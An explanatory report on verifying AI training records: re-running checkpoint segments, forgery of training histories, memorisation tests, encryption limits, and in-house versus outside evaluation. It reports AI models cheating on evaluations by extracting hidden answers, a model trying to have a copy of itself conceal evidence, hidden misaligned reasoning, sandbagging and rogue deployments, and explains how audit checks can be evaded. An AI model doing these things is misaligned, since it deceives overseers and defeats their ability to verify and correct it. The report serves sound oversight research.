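It is harder to establish whether an exposure did any harm. The reviewer at Redwood Research thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. He estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning worrying things, such as a desire for power. Suppose a model had mentioned such a desire in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader had penalized it only in those. They would make up about 15 of every million rollouts, too few for OpenAI's measurements to detect, but in a large enough run the penalties might still have taught the model to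 stop mentioning the desire.

To judge this, a reader would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which OpenAI left out because it is commercially sensitive. OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding to its post, but he still concluded that the post would not convince anyone who suspected the company of cherry-picking its evidence. Such a reader would want to see the training records and know that they were genuine.

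## How is a training transcript checked, and why must encrypted weights be decrypted?

A verifier checks a training transcript by re-running short stretches of the training and comparing the resulting weights with those the developer reported. Repeating the whole run would be too expensive. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Verifiers therefore re-run a sample and check the rest with tests that need less computing. Nearly all of these checks require unencrypted weights, so encryption can protect the weights before and after a check but usually not during it.

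### Re-running a segment

A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier wants to check number 612. Segment re-running has four steps:

1. The developer produces checkpoints 611 and 612, the settings, and the data for the segment. The verifier checks each file against the developer's earlier commitments.
2. The verifier loads checkpoint 611 into the training program.
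3. The program trains on the stated data, in the stated order and with the stated settings, until it reaches its own version of checkpoint 612.
4. The verifier measures how far this version is from the developer's.

The starting checkpoint needs more than the weights and the optimizer's running averages. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients. The system's checkpoints also include the state of the random-number generator and the current positions in the data and in the schedule that controls the size of updates. If any of these is missing, an honest developer's segment can fail the check.

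A raw distance between two sets of weights means little, because some segments move the weights much further than others. Choi and colleagues therefore divide it by the distance the weights travelled during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ is the starting checkpoint, Wᵢ is the developer's next checkpoint, and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's version of it. The double bars mean straight-line distance, treating each checkpoint as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If both versions end 10 units from the start and 0.2 units from each other, the error is 0.02. If the developer had made up its checkpoint by moving 10 units in a random direction, the error would be about 1.4, because two unrelated directions in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed tolerance.

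Passing this check shows that the stated data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. It does not show how the developer obtained the starting checkpoint, which depends on all the earlier segments.

### Why the check needs a tolerance

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why this happens constantly in training. An AI chip splits each large multiplication among thousands of parallel threads. Different chip models split the work differently, and small delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. Since every update starts from the result of the last, the differences build up.

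Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original. They trained a small image-recognition network for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same data, order and starting weights. On their scale, an error of 1 is the distance between two independently trained networks. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, but repeating the whole run gave about 0.96. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations reduced the whole-run error to about 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't produce the same reduction for a larger network. Even a verifier with unlimited money would therefore have to compare short segments of the run.

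If the tolerance is too strict, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too loose, a forged checkpoint can pass. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set the acceptable range, but somebody would still have to work out a suitable value for each combination of model and hardware.

Srivastava and colleagues try to remove the noise instead. In their method, the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and regularly rounds the results to 32 bits. This erases most small differences between chips, but occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies those choices. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of 23 million and 117 million weights. Developers of large models normally train with numbers of 16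 bits or fewer for speed, so this method would make their training much slower.

Xia and colleagues got a more encouraging result, reproducing 2,100 training steps exactly in a 16-bit format on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. However, they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also describe another 2026 system, Hawkeye, which exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's chips on an ordinary processor. These results suggest that the noise is mostly an engineering problem, but fully training a leading model across thousands of chips is a harder case.

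If training could be repeated exactly, the developer would have to hand over less. A verifier who reproduced checkpoint 612 bit for bit could hash it and compare the hash with the developer's commitment, without receiving the developer's copy. But the verifier would still need all of checkpoint 611 as a starting point.

Srivastava and colleagues propose a scheme for settling disputes in which an auditor repeats the entire training and hashes its checkpoints as the trainer did. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first segment on which they disagree, and a judge has to re-run only that segment. This suits a small company that has paid someone to fine-tune a model. It would be far too costly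 as a routine check on a leading developer, because the auditor has to pay for the whole run again.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the developer has faked 5% of the segments and the verifier re-runs 45 chosen at random. Each choice has a 95% chance of missing the fakes, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%.

The number of segments to re-run hardly depends on the total number of segments, so more frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed for the check. Re-running 45 segments out of 1,000 repeats 4.5% of the training, while 45 out of 10,000 is only 0.45%. But 10,000 checkpoints of four terabytes each would take up 40 petabytes. If a run took 90 days, each of its 1,000 segments took about two hours, and re-running 45 of them would occupy the original chips for about four days. A verifier could use fewer chips for longer, but this would divide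 the calculations differently and could add noise.

Sampling is much weaker against small frauds. If the developer faked 1% of the segments, 45 re-runs have only about a 36% chance of catching it, and the verifier would need about 230 for a 90% chance. If it faked one segment in 1,000, 45 re-runs have a 4.5% chance. A dishonest developer may need to fake only one segment, because Xia and colleagues point out that training can continue correctly from a corrupted checkpoint, so every later segment would pass. Random re-running is therefore good evidence for claims about the bulk of a run, such as how much computation it used, but poor evidence that the developer never briefly trained the model on something it shouldn't have.

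The developer must not know which segments the verifier will choose. In the protocol that Xia and colleagues propose, the developer first seals its records with a hash. Both sides then wait for the next number from a public source of random numbers and combine it with the hash to select the segments. Neither side can predict or influence the choice. (Their working prototype used random numbers generated locally, after the sealing.)

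A verifier may catch more forgeries by checking suspicious segments than by choosing segments at random. Jia and colleagues re-run the largest updates in each pass through the data, where a lazy forger's errors tend to show up, but a forger who knows this rule can keep its fake updates small. Xia and colleagues combine random choice with a ranking based on sudden changes in the model's error and in the size of its updates. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the top of the ranking contained 9 of 15 steps in which they had changed the learning rate (the setting that scales each update), but only 1 of 15 steps in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates.

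These savings are probably overstated, because the researchers used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check. A real verifier does not know what kind of cheating to expect, so a purely random sample seems the safer default.

Sampling also limits how much of the training data the verifier sees. If a run uses each document once, re-running 4.5% of the segments exposes about 4.5% of the data. The exposure grows if the run makes many passes over the same data. A verifier who re-runs a random 1% of each pass would have seen about 87% of the data after 200 passes, according to a formula from Jia and colleagues.

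The weights have no such protection. Every re-run needs a complete checkpoint. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model, so a verifier who takes away even one late segment has most of what a thief would want.

### When a false history really does lead to the right weights

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning mainly to settle ownership. If two companies claim the same model, the one that trained it can produce the intermediate checkpoints, while a thief would have to do at least as much work as the original training to produce them. The scheme also lets someone who has hired outside computers check that those computers did the training properly.

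Auditing a developer is harder because the suspect is the company that really did the training, and the effort of forgery may not deter it. Choi and colleagues call their version of the problem Proof-of-Training-Data, because the verifier wants to know which data produced the weights as well as whether somebody did enough work. Shavit's broader problem, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, also covers the training settings. Under his proposal, AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer must then produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint.

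Other researchers soon found ways to forge a Proof-of-Learning. The crudest is to declare the final weights to be the starting weights and report no training. A subtler method is to choose starting weights close to the final ones and claim they were random. A forger can also fabricate documents, or rearrange real ones, so that each update moves the weights in the desired direction. Re-running the training does not expose such a forgery, because the false data does lead from one checkpoint to the next.

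Choi and colleagues block these attacks by not letting the developer choose the starting weights or the data order. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a short random number, and hashes the result. The final hash is the random seed, which a public program uses to generate the starting weights and the data order. Changing one comma in one document changes the seed, which produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. A forger with a false dataset can therefore only try one version after another and hope that training happens to end near the real weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible in practice and leave a proof to later work.

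The verifier can use the documents' hashes to check the seed without reading the documents. But developers would have to adopt the procedure before training starts, so the verifier can't use it to audit existing models.

### A cheaper test based on memory

A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues use this to test every segment without re-running it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

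M(d, W) = average error on held-out documents − error on d

where the held-out documents are ones that the developer kept out of training. If the developer claims to have used certain documents in segment 9, their memorisation should jump at checkpoint 9. If the developer invented checkpoint 9, there will be no jump.

The same idea gives an estimate of how much claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much the model's error on each held-out document changed during the segment, and finds the range that contains the 10% of documents on which the model improved least. About 10% of the claimed documents would also fall in that range if the developer had skipped them all, and far fewer would if it had used them all. A share of 5% would mean that the developer skipped at most about half. Because this is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to re-run the segment but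 does not prove cheating.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in the larger models. By the end of training, it had weakened in the smallest Pythia model but was still clear in the largest, which is some evidence that it would also appear in much larger models.

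The test takes little computation because the verifier needs only about 1% of the documents and the model only has to predict them, which takes about a third of the computation of a training step. The protocol needs four such measurements, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. This figure excludes re-running segments. Re-running 45 out of 1,000 would bring the total to about 6%.

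| What the developer does | What could reveal it | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join | Yes |
| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memory of their supposed data | Yes |
| Claims data that it skipped | Too many of the documents look new to the model | Yes, even for fairly small amounts |
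| Secretly adds a lot of data to a segment | The weights move further than they should | Yes, after a re-run; the memorisation test shows nothing |
| Secretly adds a little data to a few segments | Nothing reliable | No |
| Makes tiny direct changes to the weights | Nothing reliable | No |
| Lowers the learning rate to disguise extra data | Possibly a re-run of that segment | Untested |

In the test of secret additions, 5% more data was detectable when it came from a different source (computer code, in a model trained on web text). Adding 50% more of the same kind of text was also detectable. The memorisation test cannot detect either addition, because the verifier cannot test documents it does not know about.

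Some of the attacks a safety auditor would care about most get through. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations, because these may involve very little data. They don't claim that their list of attacks is complete, and they think a clever combination of attacks might defeat tests that catch each one separately. Srivastava and colleagues also object that models may not always show this temporary memory. The test takes little compute and is best seen as a way to decide what to re-run.

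### Reinforcement learning

The 2023 protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, which is a large gap. The seed depends on the training data, but in reinforcement learning the rollouts do not exist when training starts. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrives in several large batches, with a new seed for each. But a developer using reinforcement learning already has the current weights when it records each batch of rollouts, so it could manufacture rollouts that push the weights in a chosen direction.

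Part of the check should still work. Given the rollouts and their scores, the update is ordinary arithmetic, and a verifier could re-run it like any other segment. The hard part is confirming that the rollouts and scores are genuine.

A verifier could load the checkpoint that supposedly generated a rollout and calculate how likely it was to produce those words. If it would almost never produce them, something is wrong. The verifier could also repeat the task in its environment if the environment always responds in the same way, which a self-contained programming exercise might do but a live website won't.

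Re-running the grader could expose a false claim that graders never saw the model's chain of thought. Suppose the developer deleted the chains of thought from the saved grader inputs. When the verifier runs the grader on the edited inputs, the score will differ from the recorded one wherever the chain of thought affected the original score. Those are also the only rollouts in which the exposure could have affected training. The main problem is that many graders are language models, which may score the same answer differently from one run to the next, so a small discrepancy would be weak evidence.

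Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, recorded reinforcement learning agents on two simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and replayed the recorded actions exactly. He stresses that the replay verifies only the record. It does not recover the weights, the optimizer's state or the updates, and it can't establish that whoever made the record was honest. His agents were tiny, but the same limits apply to replaying a large model's rollouts.

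*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes almost the opposite approach, in which an auditor with the finished weights but no training logs tries to infer whether the developer used a particular prompt in reinforcement learning. Prompts the model already handled well leave little trace, because it had little left to learn from them. The auditor also needs a particular prompt to test, so the method could catch a developer that denied using a known set of problems, but could not reveal problems the auditor didn't already know about. Neither method verifies how a developer carried out a reinforcement learning run on a large language model.

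### What encryption can and cannot protect

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Encryption at rest protects a checkpoint on a disk, so a thief who takes the disk gets nothing useful. Encryption in transit protects the checkpoint as it moves between computers. Encryption in use, which is harder to achieve, would protect it while a chip is calculating with it.

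Suppose a model has to multiply a weight of 0.25 by 8, which gives 2. Ordinary encryption turns the 0.25 into random-looking bits. A chip could multiply those bits by 8, but decrypting the result would give nonsense, because the encryption does not preserve arithmetic. A model does billions of such multiplications for each prediction and many more for each training step.

Testing the model, re-running a segment of training and measuring memorisation all require the decrypted weights. So does the final comparison of checkpoints, because two nearly identical checkpoints look unrelated once encrypted.

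A hash can't replace the checkpoint's numbers either, because a made-up checkpoint also has a valid hash. In the system that Xia and colleagues describe, the auditor therefore re-runs the training and sees the opened checkpoints and data, even though the developer has already sealed its records.

The need to decrypt weights is a practical limit, with exceptions. Cryptographers have methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, and zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a fact about its weights without showing them, though the developer would still use the decrypted weights to make the proof. Srivastava and colleagues judged in 2024 that proof-based methods were hard to scale to real AI systems. Some chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory but decrypts it inside a protected part of the chip before calculating.

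A proposal that encrypts the training record may still let the verifier read it. In Proof-of-Learning, the developer encrypts its proof with the verifier's public key. Anyone can encrypt a file with this key, but only the verifier can decrypt it. The developer then signs the encrypted file and can publish it with a date. The encryption prevents a rival from copying the proof and claiming the model, but the verifier decrypts the checkpoints before re-running the training and can ask for the data as well. Jia and colleagues describe this verifier as "honest and trusted". That assumption is reasonable for a court deciding who owns a model that may already be public, but much harder to accept for a developer whose unreleased weights are its main asset.

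The weights therefore have to be decrypted on some machine, and whoever controls that machine has an advantage. If the verifier controls it, the verifier can be confident that the check really ran, but the developer has to trust the verifier not to keep a copy of the weights. Few verifiers own enough chips to re-run a segment of a leading model's training anyway. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer might give the verifier only hashes, and supply the full files only to a secure cluster that runs the check. Shavit similarly suggests that the two sides could do the re-run jointly. Both ideas depend on a computer that neither side can secretly control.

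If the verifier re-runs segments of the training on the developer's own machine, the weights stay where they already are. No person has to look at them, because re-running 45 segments produces only 45 error values. But a dishonest developer could have the machine report small errors without doing the training. The verifier could secretly alter some of the data for one segment and see whether the reported error rises. This would expose a program that always reports success, but not one that first compares the data with the developer's own copy and cheats only when the two match.

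## Is verification by the developer's own staff credible?

Somebody has to decrypt the weights to check them, and the simplest option is for the developer's own employees to do it on the machine where the developer already keeps them. In-house verification can be quite good at catching a team that hides a problem from its own company. It is much less convincing when the company's leaders want to hide the problem, because they control the evidence and employ the people who check it.

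### How an in-house check would work

Suppose a developer has to show that a training run followed some rule. A thorough in-house check would go roughly like this:

1. The company appoints a verification team that had no part in training the model and whose bonuses do not depend on its release.
2. During the run, software copies the checkpoints, data, settings, rollouts and grader inputs to storage that the training team cannot alter.
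3. The verification team hashes the files, picks segments at random and re-runs them on the company's chips. It also reads a sample of the rollouts and searches the rest with automatic detectors.
4. The team reports its findings to the board or a regulator, including anything it could not check.
5. The company keeps the files and the team's notes, so that somebody else could repeat the work.

Having the developer's own staff verify training keeps the secrets inside the company, though a few employees may see them who otherwise wouldn't have. The team also has the original chips and software, so its re-runs should match the developer's checkpoints more closely than re-runs on other hardware would. It can therefore set a stricter tolerance for differences. If an entry in the records looks odd, the team can ask the engineer who wrote the code.

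The developer's own staff can also start work on the first day of training, whereas an outsider might arrive too late. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its published report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a three-week evaluation in 2025 by METR, an outside evaluator. METR thought it unlikely that the model could sabotage AI development or spread copies of itself beyond human control. But it noted that if it had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed. Such a model could do harm while only OpenAI's employees were using it, and someone could already have stolen its weights.

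### Who controls the evidence

Suppose the company announces that its team re-ran 45 segments and all of them passed. To accept this, an outsider has to believe that the team received the real files, chose the segments at random, ran the training program and reported every failure. Dishonest managers could interfere with any of these steps, for example by giving the team the transcript of a different run.

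A developer could also check one model and sell another. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public body to manage training data, concludes that outsiders can do little about this if only the developer has the final weights. One remedy in the paper is for the verifier to send a hash of the checked weights to the cloud company that runs the model for customers. The cloud company then compares it with the hash of the file it receives from the developer. This assumes the cloud company is independent of the developer, but Amazon and Google, which both supply computing to Anthropic, are also investors in it.

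Checkers who hold shares in the company could also lose money if their findings delay a release. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It still needs the companies' goodwill to get that access, but its staff do not profit when a model goes on sale.

Even when the records are accurate, a developer's staff can choose the method that gives the most flattering result. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when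 it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. An in-house team could have published only the one that suited the company.

Employees can also be sincerely wrong about their own work. For the section on automated AI research in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about their use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it recommended reframing the survey questions, asking more people and offering finer-grained answer options.

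We have good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the 19% figure is out of date, but programmers may still be poor judges of their own speed.

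### Publishing commitments during training

Shavit suggests that responsible companies publicly disclose hashed transcripts of their large training runs. A company might publish one hash each week, covering that week's checkpoints, data, rollouts, grader code and fault log. If an accident led to an investigation a year later, the company could not rewrite the record of week 12 without detection.

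Choi and colleagues suggest a hash tree for the training data, which would also suit the rest of the transcript. The developer hashes each file, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It can later prove that a file was among a million by revealing only that file and about 20 hashes, so the other files stay secret.

A hash tree would also help whistleblowers. If an employee gave a regulator a single incriminating rollout, the hashes that connect it to the published hash, and any random number the company had mixed in, the company could not dismiss the rollout as a forgery. This is useful for safety, though a company's lawyers may oppose hash trees partly for this reason.

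Like any commitment, published hashes would not expose a false record or an undisclosed model. Shavit also describes how a developer could keep every reported run below a legal threshold by reporting one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. He proposes requiring each run to start from random weights that the verifier can check. The rule would need an exception for fine-tuning, which legitimately starts from an existing model.

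Weekly hashes would help somewhat with reinforcement learning, where the developer can't commit to all the data before training. A forger would have to invent each week's rollouts that week, before knowing what an investigator might later compare them with.

A developer has little to fear from publishing hashes of its files if it expects that nobody will open them. Choi and colleagues sketch a test in which the developer does most of the computing. The verifier picks a segment of the training run, and the developer re-trains it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments between those checkpoints, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough for the verifier to re-run. Dividing by ten three times would reduce a segment of 1,000 steps to a single step.

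However, a forger could confine the false part to one piece in ten, and a verifier who picked one at random would usually miss it. The verifier would still need the weights for the last piece. Choi and colleagues leave the idea to future work.

### Signed statements

For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The evaluator lists the assumptions its conclusions depend on, and the company attests to its own conduct by saying whether it can confirm each one.

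OpenAI's system card summarises some of the answers. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results.

METR could test some of this indirectly. It could read the model's reasoning in some tests, and it used a monitor based on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to search 789 runs. The monitor found no clear evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. But METR could not learn from those runs what OpenAI's graders had rewarded, so it had to take the company's word for that. METR said that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence in its results. That seems fair, because a specific written falsehood is riskier for a company than a vague reassurance, but the answers fall well short of confirmation.

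Anthropic gave a wrong answer to a similar checklist a few months later, apparently in good faith. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on its models' chains of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The answer mattered because METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether Claude Opus 4 could pursue misaligned aims without writing about them.

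A penalty for signing without checking might have prevented this mistake, though a penalty for lying would not have. It would also discourage evasive wording, such as a company truthfully stating that it knows of no evidence of a problem when it has never looked for any. METR's checklist addresses this in at least one place, where the company has to confirm that nobody saw the model deliberately underperform during training and that it was running monitoring that should have detected such behaviour.

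Penalties for deliberate lies have to be very large to deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a false statement lets a company release a model early, the early release is worth $500 million, and the chance of being caught is 5%. A fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make the lie unprofitable. If outside checks raised the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough. Deterrence also depends on someone being able to read the statement and challenge it. METR published the questions it put to Anthropic but could not publish the answers.

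### Reporting lines and employees who speak up

A verification team that reports to a committee of the board is harder for an executive to silence, especially if the committee sets the team's pay and must approve any dismissal. Internal auditors of financial accounts at large companies often have a similar arrangement. But most directors work part-time and cannot read a training transcript themselves, and the investors they answer to may want the model released as much as the executives do. Sending the same report directly to a regulator would be more reassuring. Neither arrangement helps if management doesn't give the team the files it needs.

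Somebody in the company would usually know about a forgery. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among the simplest ways to verify an AI agreement, since they need no new technology. But their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If 50 people know about a forgery and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If only five people know, it is about 10%. In practice the chances are not independent, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fear the same employer. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers in some cases.

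METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle over the sabotage risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. This is weak evidence because it comes from the company, and because the lack of reports could mean either that staff saw no problems or that they were afraid to report them.

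METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's checklist answers, so that anyone who knew an answer to be false could notice it. It arranged private interviews with employees who had not seen those answers, but held only one before publication, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview can hardly rule out deception, but a false story would be much harder to maintain across twenty interviews with people METR chose from those who ran the training.

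### Outside review of the internal review

As an experiment in accountability, Anthropic (2025) wrote a sabotage risk report assessing the risk that Claude Opus 4 would, on its own initiative, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. It had the report reviewed twice, by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR.

METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that the model did not cross an important capability threshold. METR examined Anthropic's argument, mostly through documents and answers from staff, and did not re-run any training.

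An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low. It also compared the redacted report with the original and judged the cuts small and reasonable, which is a good answer to the suspicion that a company redacts whatever embarrasses it.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much "effective compute" had increased between models. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The estimates mattered because they helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. Re-running a few segments of training and inspecting the settings could have tested the part of the estimates that concerns raw computation.

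Anthropic published both reviews even though the team that wrote the report did not endorse every concern in them. It deserves some credit for that, but the stakes were low. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so the reviewers could not have blocked anything. The case therefore does not show how the internal team would fare if its findings threatened an important release.

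Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It reviewed two dated versions of the report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public one, and it promised to publish an update if further changes affected its opinions. This is a sensible precaution, since a company could otherwise win approval for one text and publish another.

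Reviewers with access to companies' nonpublic information can reach conclusions unfavourable to those companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment that used such information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

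The developer may still control what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on nonpublic information. METR said OpenAI had not used its review to change any conclusions, but warned that the public should not regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Which claims in-house checks can support

A company's reports of its own mistakes are generally credible, because it has little to gain by inventing them. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which its models had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR took these reports as a reassuring sign that OpenAI's monitoring worked.

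A report of very few incidents would be harder to interpret, since the model might have become safer or might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says that pre-release tests can't determine which happened, and that an evaluator would need deep access to internal systems to find out.

| Claim | How far in-house verification supports it | What would make it more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Training had a particular fault | Well; the company has little reason to invent one | Figures on how many models and rollouts the fault affected |
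| The run used about this much computation | Fairly well, if the records are genuine | Weekly commitments, and an outsider who re-runs a few segments |
| Graders never saw the chain of thought | Partly; honest staff have missed such errors | A detector that searches saved grader inputs, and an outsider who draws a sample |
| The model rarely misbehaves inside the company | Weakly | Tests of the monitoring on models that researchers have trained to misbehave |
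| The company trained no other large model | Hardly at all | Records of what all its chips were doing, and interviews with many employees |

The easiest improvement is probably to let an outsider choose what the in-house team checks. After the developer publishes its hashes, a regulator could use a public random number to pick 45 segments and require the results within a week. The regulator would never see the weights, and the developer could not steer its team towards segments it knew to be clean. The developer could still invent the results, so an outsider would have to watch at least some of the re-runs and be able to tell whether the machine was really performing them.

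## What do contracts with outside verifiers protect, and how have they worked?

A developer usually wants a contract before it lets an outside verifier into its offices. The verifier promises to keep what it sees confidential, and the developer promises a certain amount of access. Such contracts are fairly good at preventing careless leaks but less good at preventing deliberate ones. Most of the public argument in 2026, however, was about how much the verifier could see and what it could publish.

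### Terms that keep the secret in

The basic protection is a non-disclosure agreement, in which the verifier promises not to reveal confidential information and normally also promises to use it only for the check. Without the second promise, a researcher who saw a training method could use it in their own work, provided they told no one. The agreement binds only the people and organisations that sign it. If an evaluator tells a friend at a rival company, the developer can sue the evaluator for breach of contract, but it needs some other law to sue the friend.

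A non-disclosure agreement mostly gives the developer a remedy after a leak, so developers add terms that make leaking harder. One such term requires the verifier to work only on the company's machines. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both used devices issued by OpenAI that "never left the premises". On its own devices, a developer can block copying and log every file that anyone opens. This protects weights quite well but does little to protect a method short enough to memorise. But the log also lets the developer see which records the verifier keeps returning to and guess what the verifier suspects.

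OpenAI had somebody accompany the two researchers on site. An observer can stop a visitor from photographing a screen and explain an unfamiliar system. But employees are less likely to describe a failure frankly while a colleague from another department is listening. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An observer could still watch the evaluators at their screens without sitting in on the interviews.

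A bar on working for two rivals at once can apply to individuals or to organisations, and in such a small field, barring organisations could leave a company without an evaluator. METR has staff at Anthropic and has also agreed to assess a model at OpenAI, so a bar on organisations would have prevented it from working with one of them. A bar on individuals is probably enough if the organisation keeps its teams' notes separate. Apollo Research's *Our norms* commits Apollo to limiting sensitive information to as few people as is practical, and to excluding anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

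Developers can do less about evaluators who later take a job with a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in California, where courts mostly refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a rival after they leave.

### Control over publication

Suppose a verifier's draft report contains the sentence "The model switched off its monitor in 3% of rollouts, because the grader gave extra credit for finishing quickly." The developer considers the detail about the grader a trade secret.

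If the contract gives the developer a right to approve the report, the developer can block its publication. With only a right to redact, it can delete the words about the grader but has to leave the 3%. Readers will then probably assume that the verifier never found the cause, unless the verifier is allowed to mention the redaction, which at least tells them that an explanation exists. Some contracts also let the verifier dispute a redaction in public, so it could tell readers that the missing words are important and, in its view, not much of a secret.

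A contract's wording can turn a company's right to redact into something close to a veto over publication. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies ask most of their suppliers for a similar promise. But if everything an evaluator learns inside the company counts as confidential, the evaluator may have nothing worth publishing without permission.

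Another solution is for the evaluator to write both private and public reports. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company. Each company approved the nonpublic information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This leaves the conclusions to the evaluator, but the companies decide how much of the evidence readers can see.

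### Would a penalty deter a leak?

If a training method were worth $100 million to a rival and the developer could trace a leak half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million ($100 million ÷ 0.5) to make leaking unprofitable. If the developer could trace only one leak in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion.

A small non-profit could not pay either sum. If it had $20 million, it could lose no more than that, and a 50% chance of losing it all deters only leaks worth less than $10 million. Writing a larger number into the contract would not help much, because American courts generally award what the developer lost in a breach of contract and tend to strike out clauses that set damages far above any plausible loss. Even a rich evaluator that leaked something worth $100 million could therefore expect to pay $100 million only half the time, although trade-secret statutes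 allow larger awards for deliberate theft.

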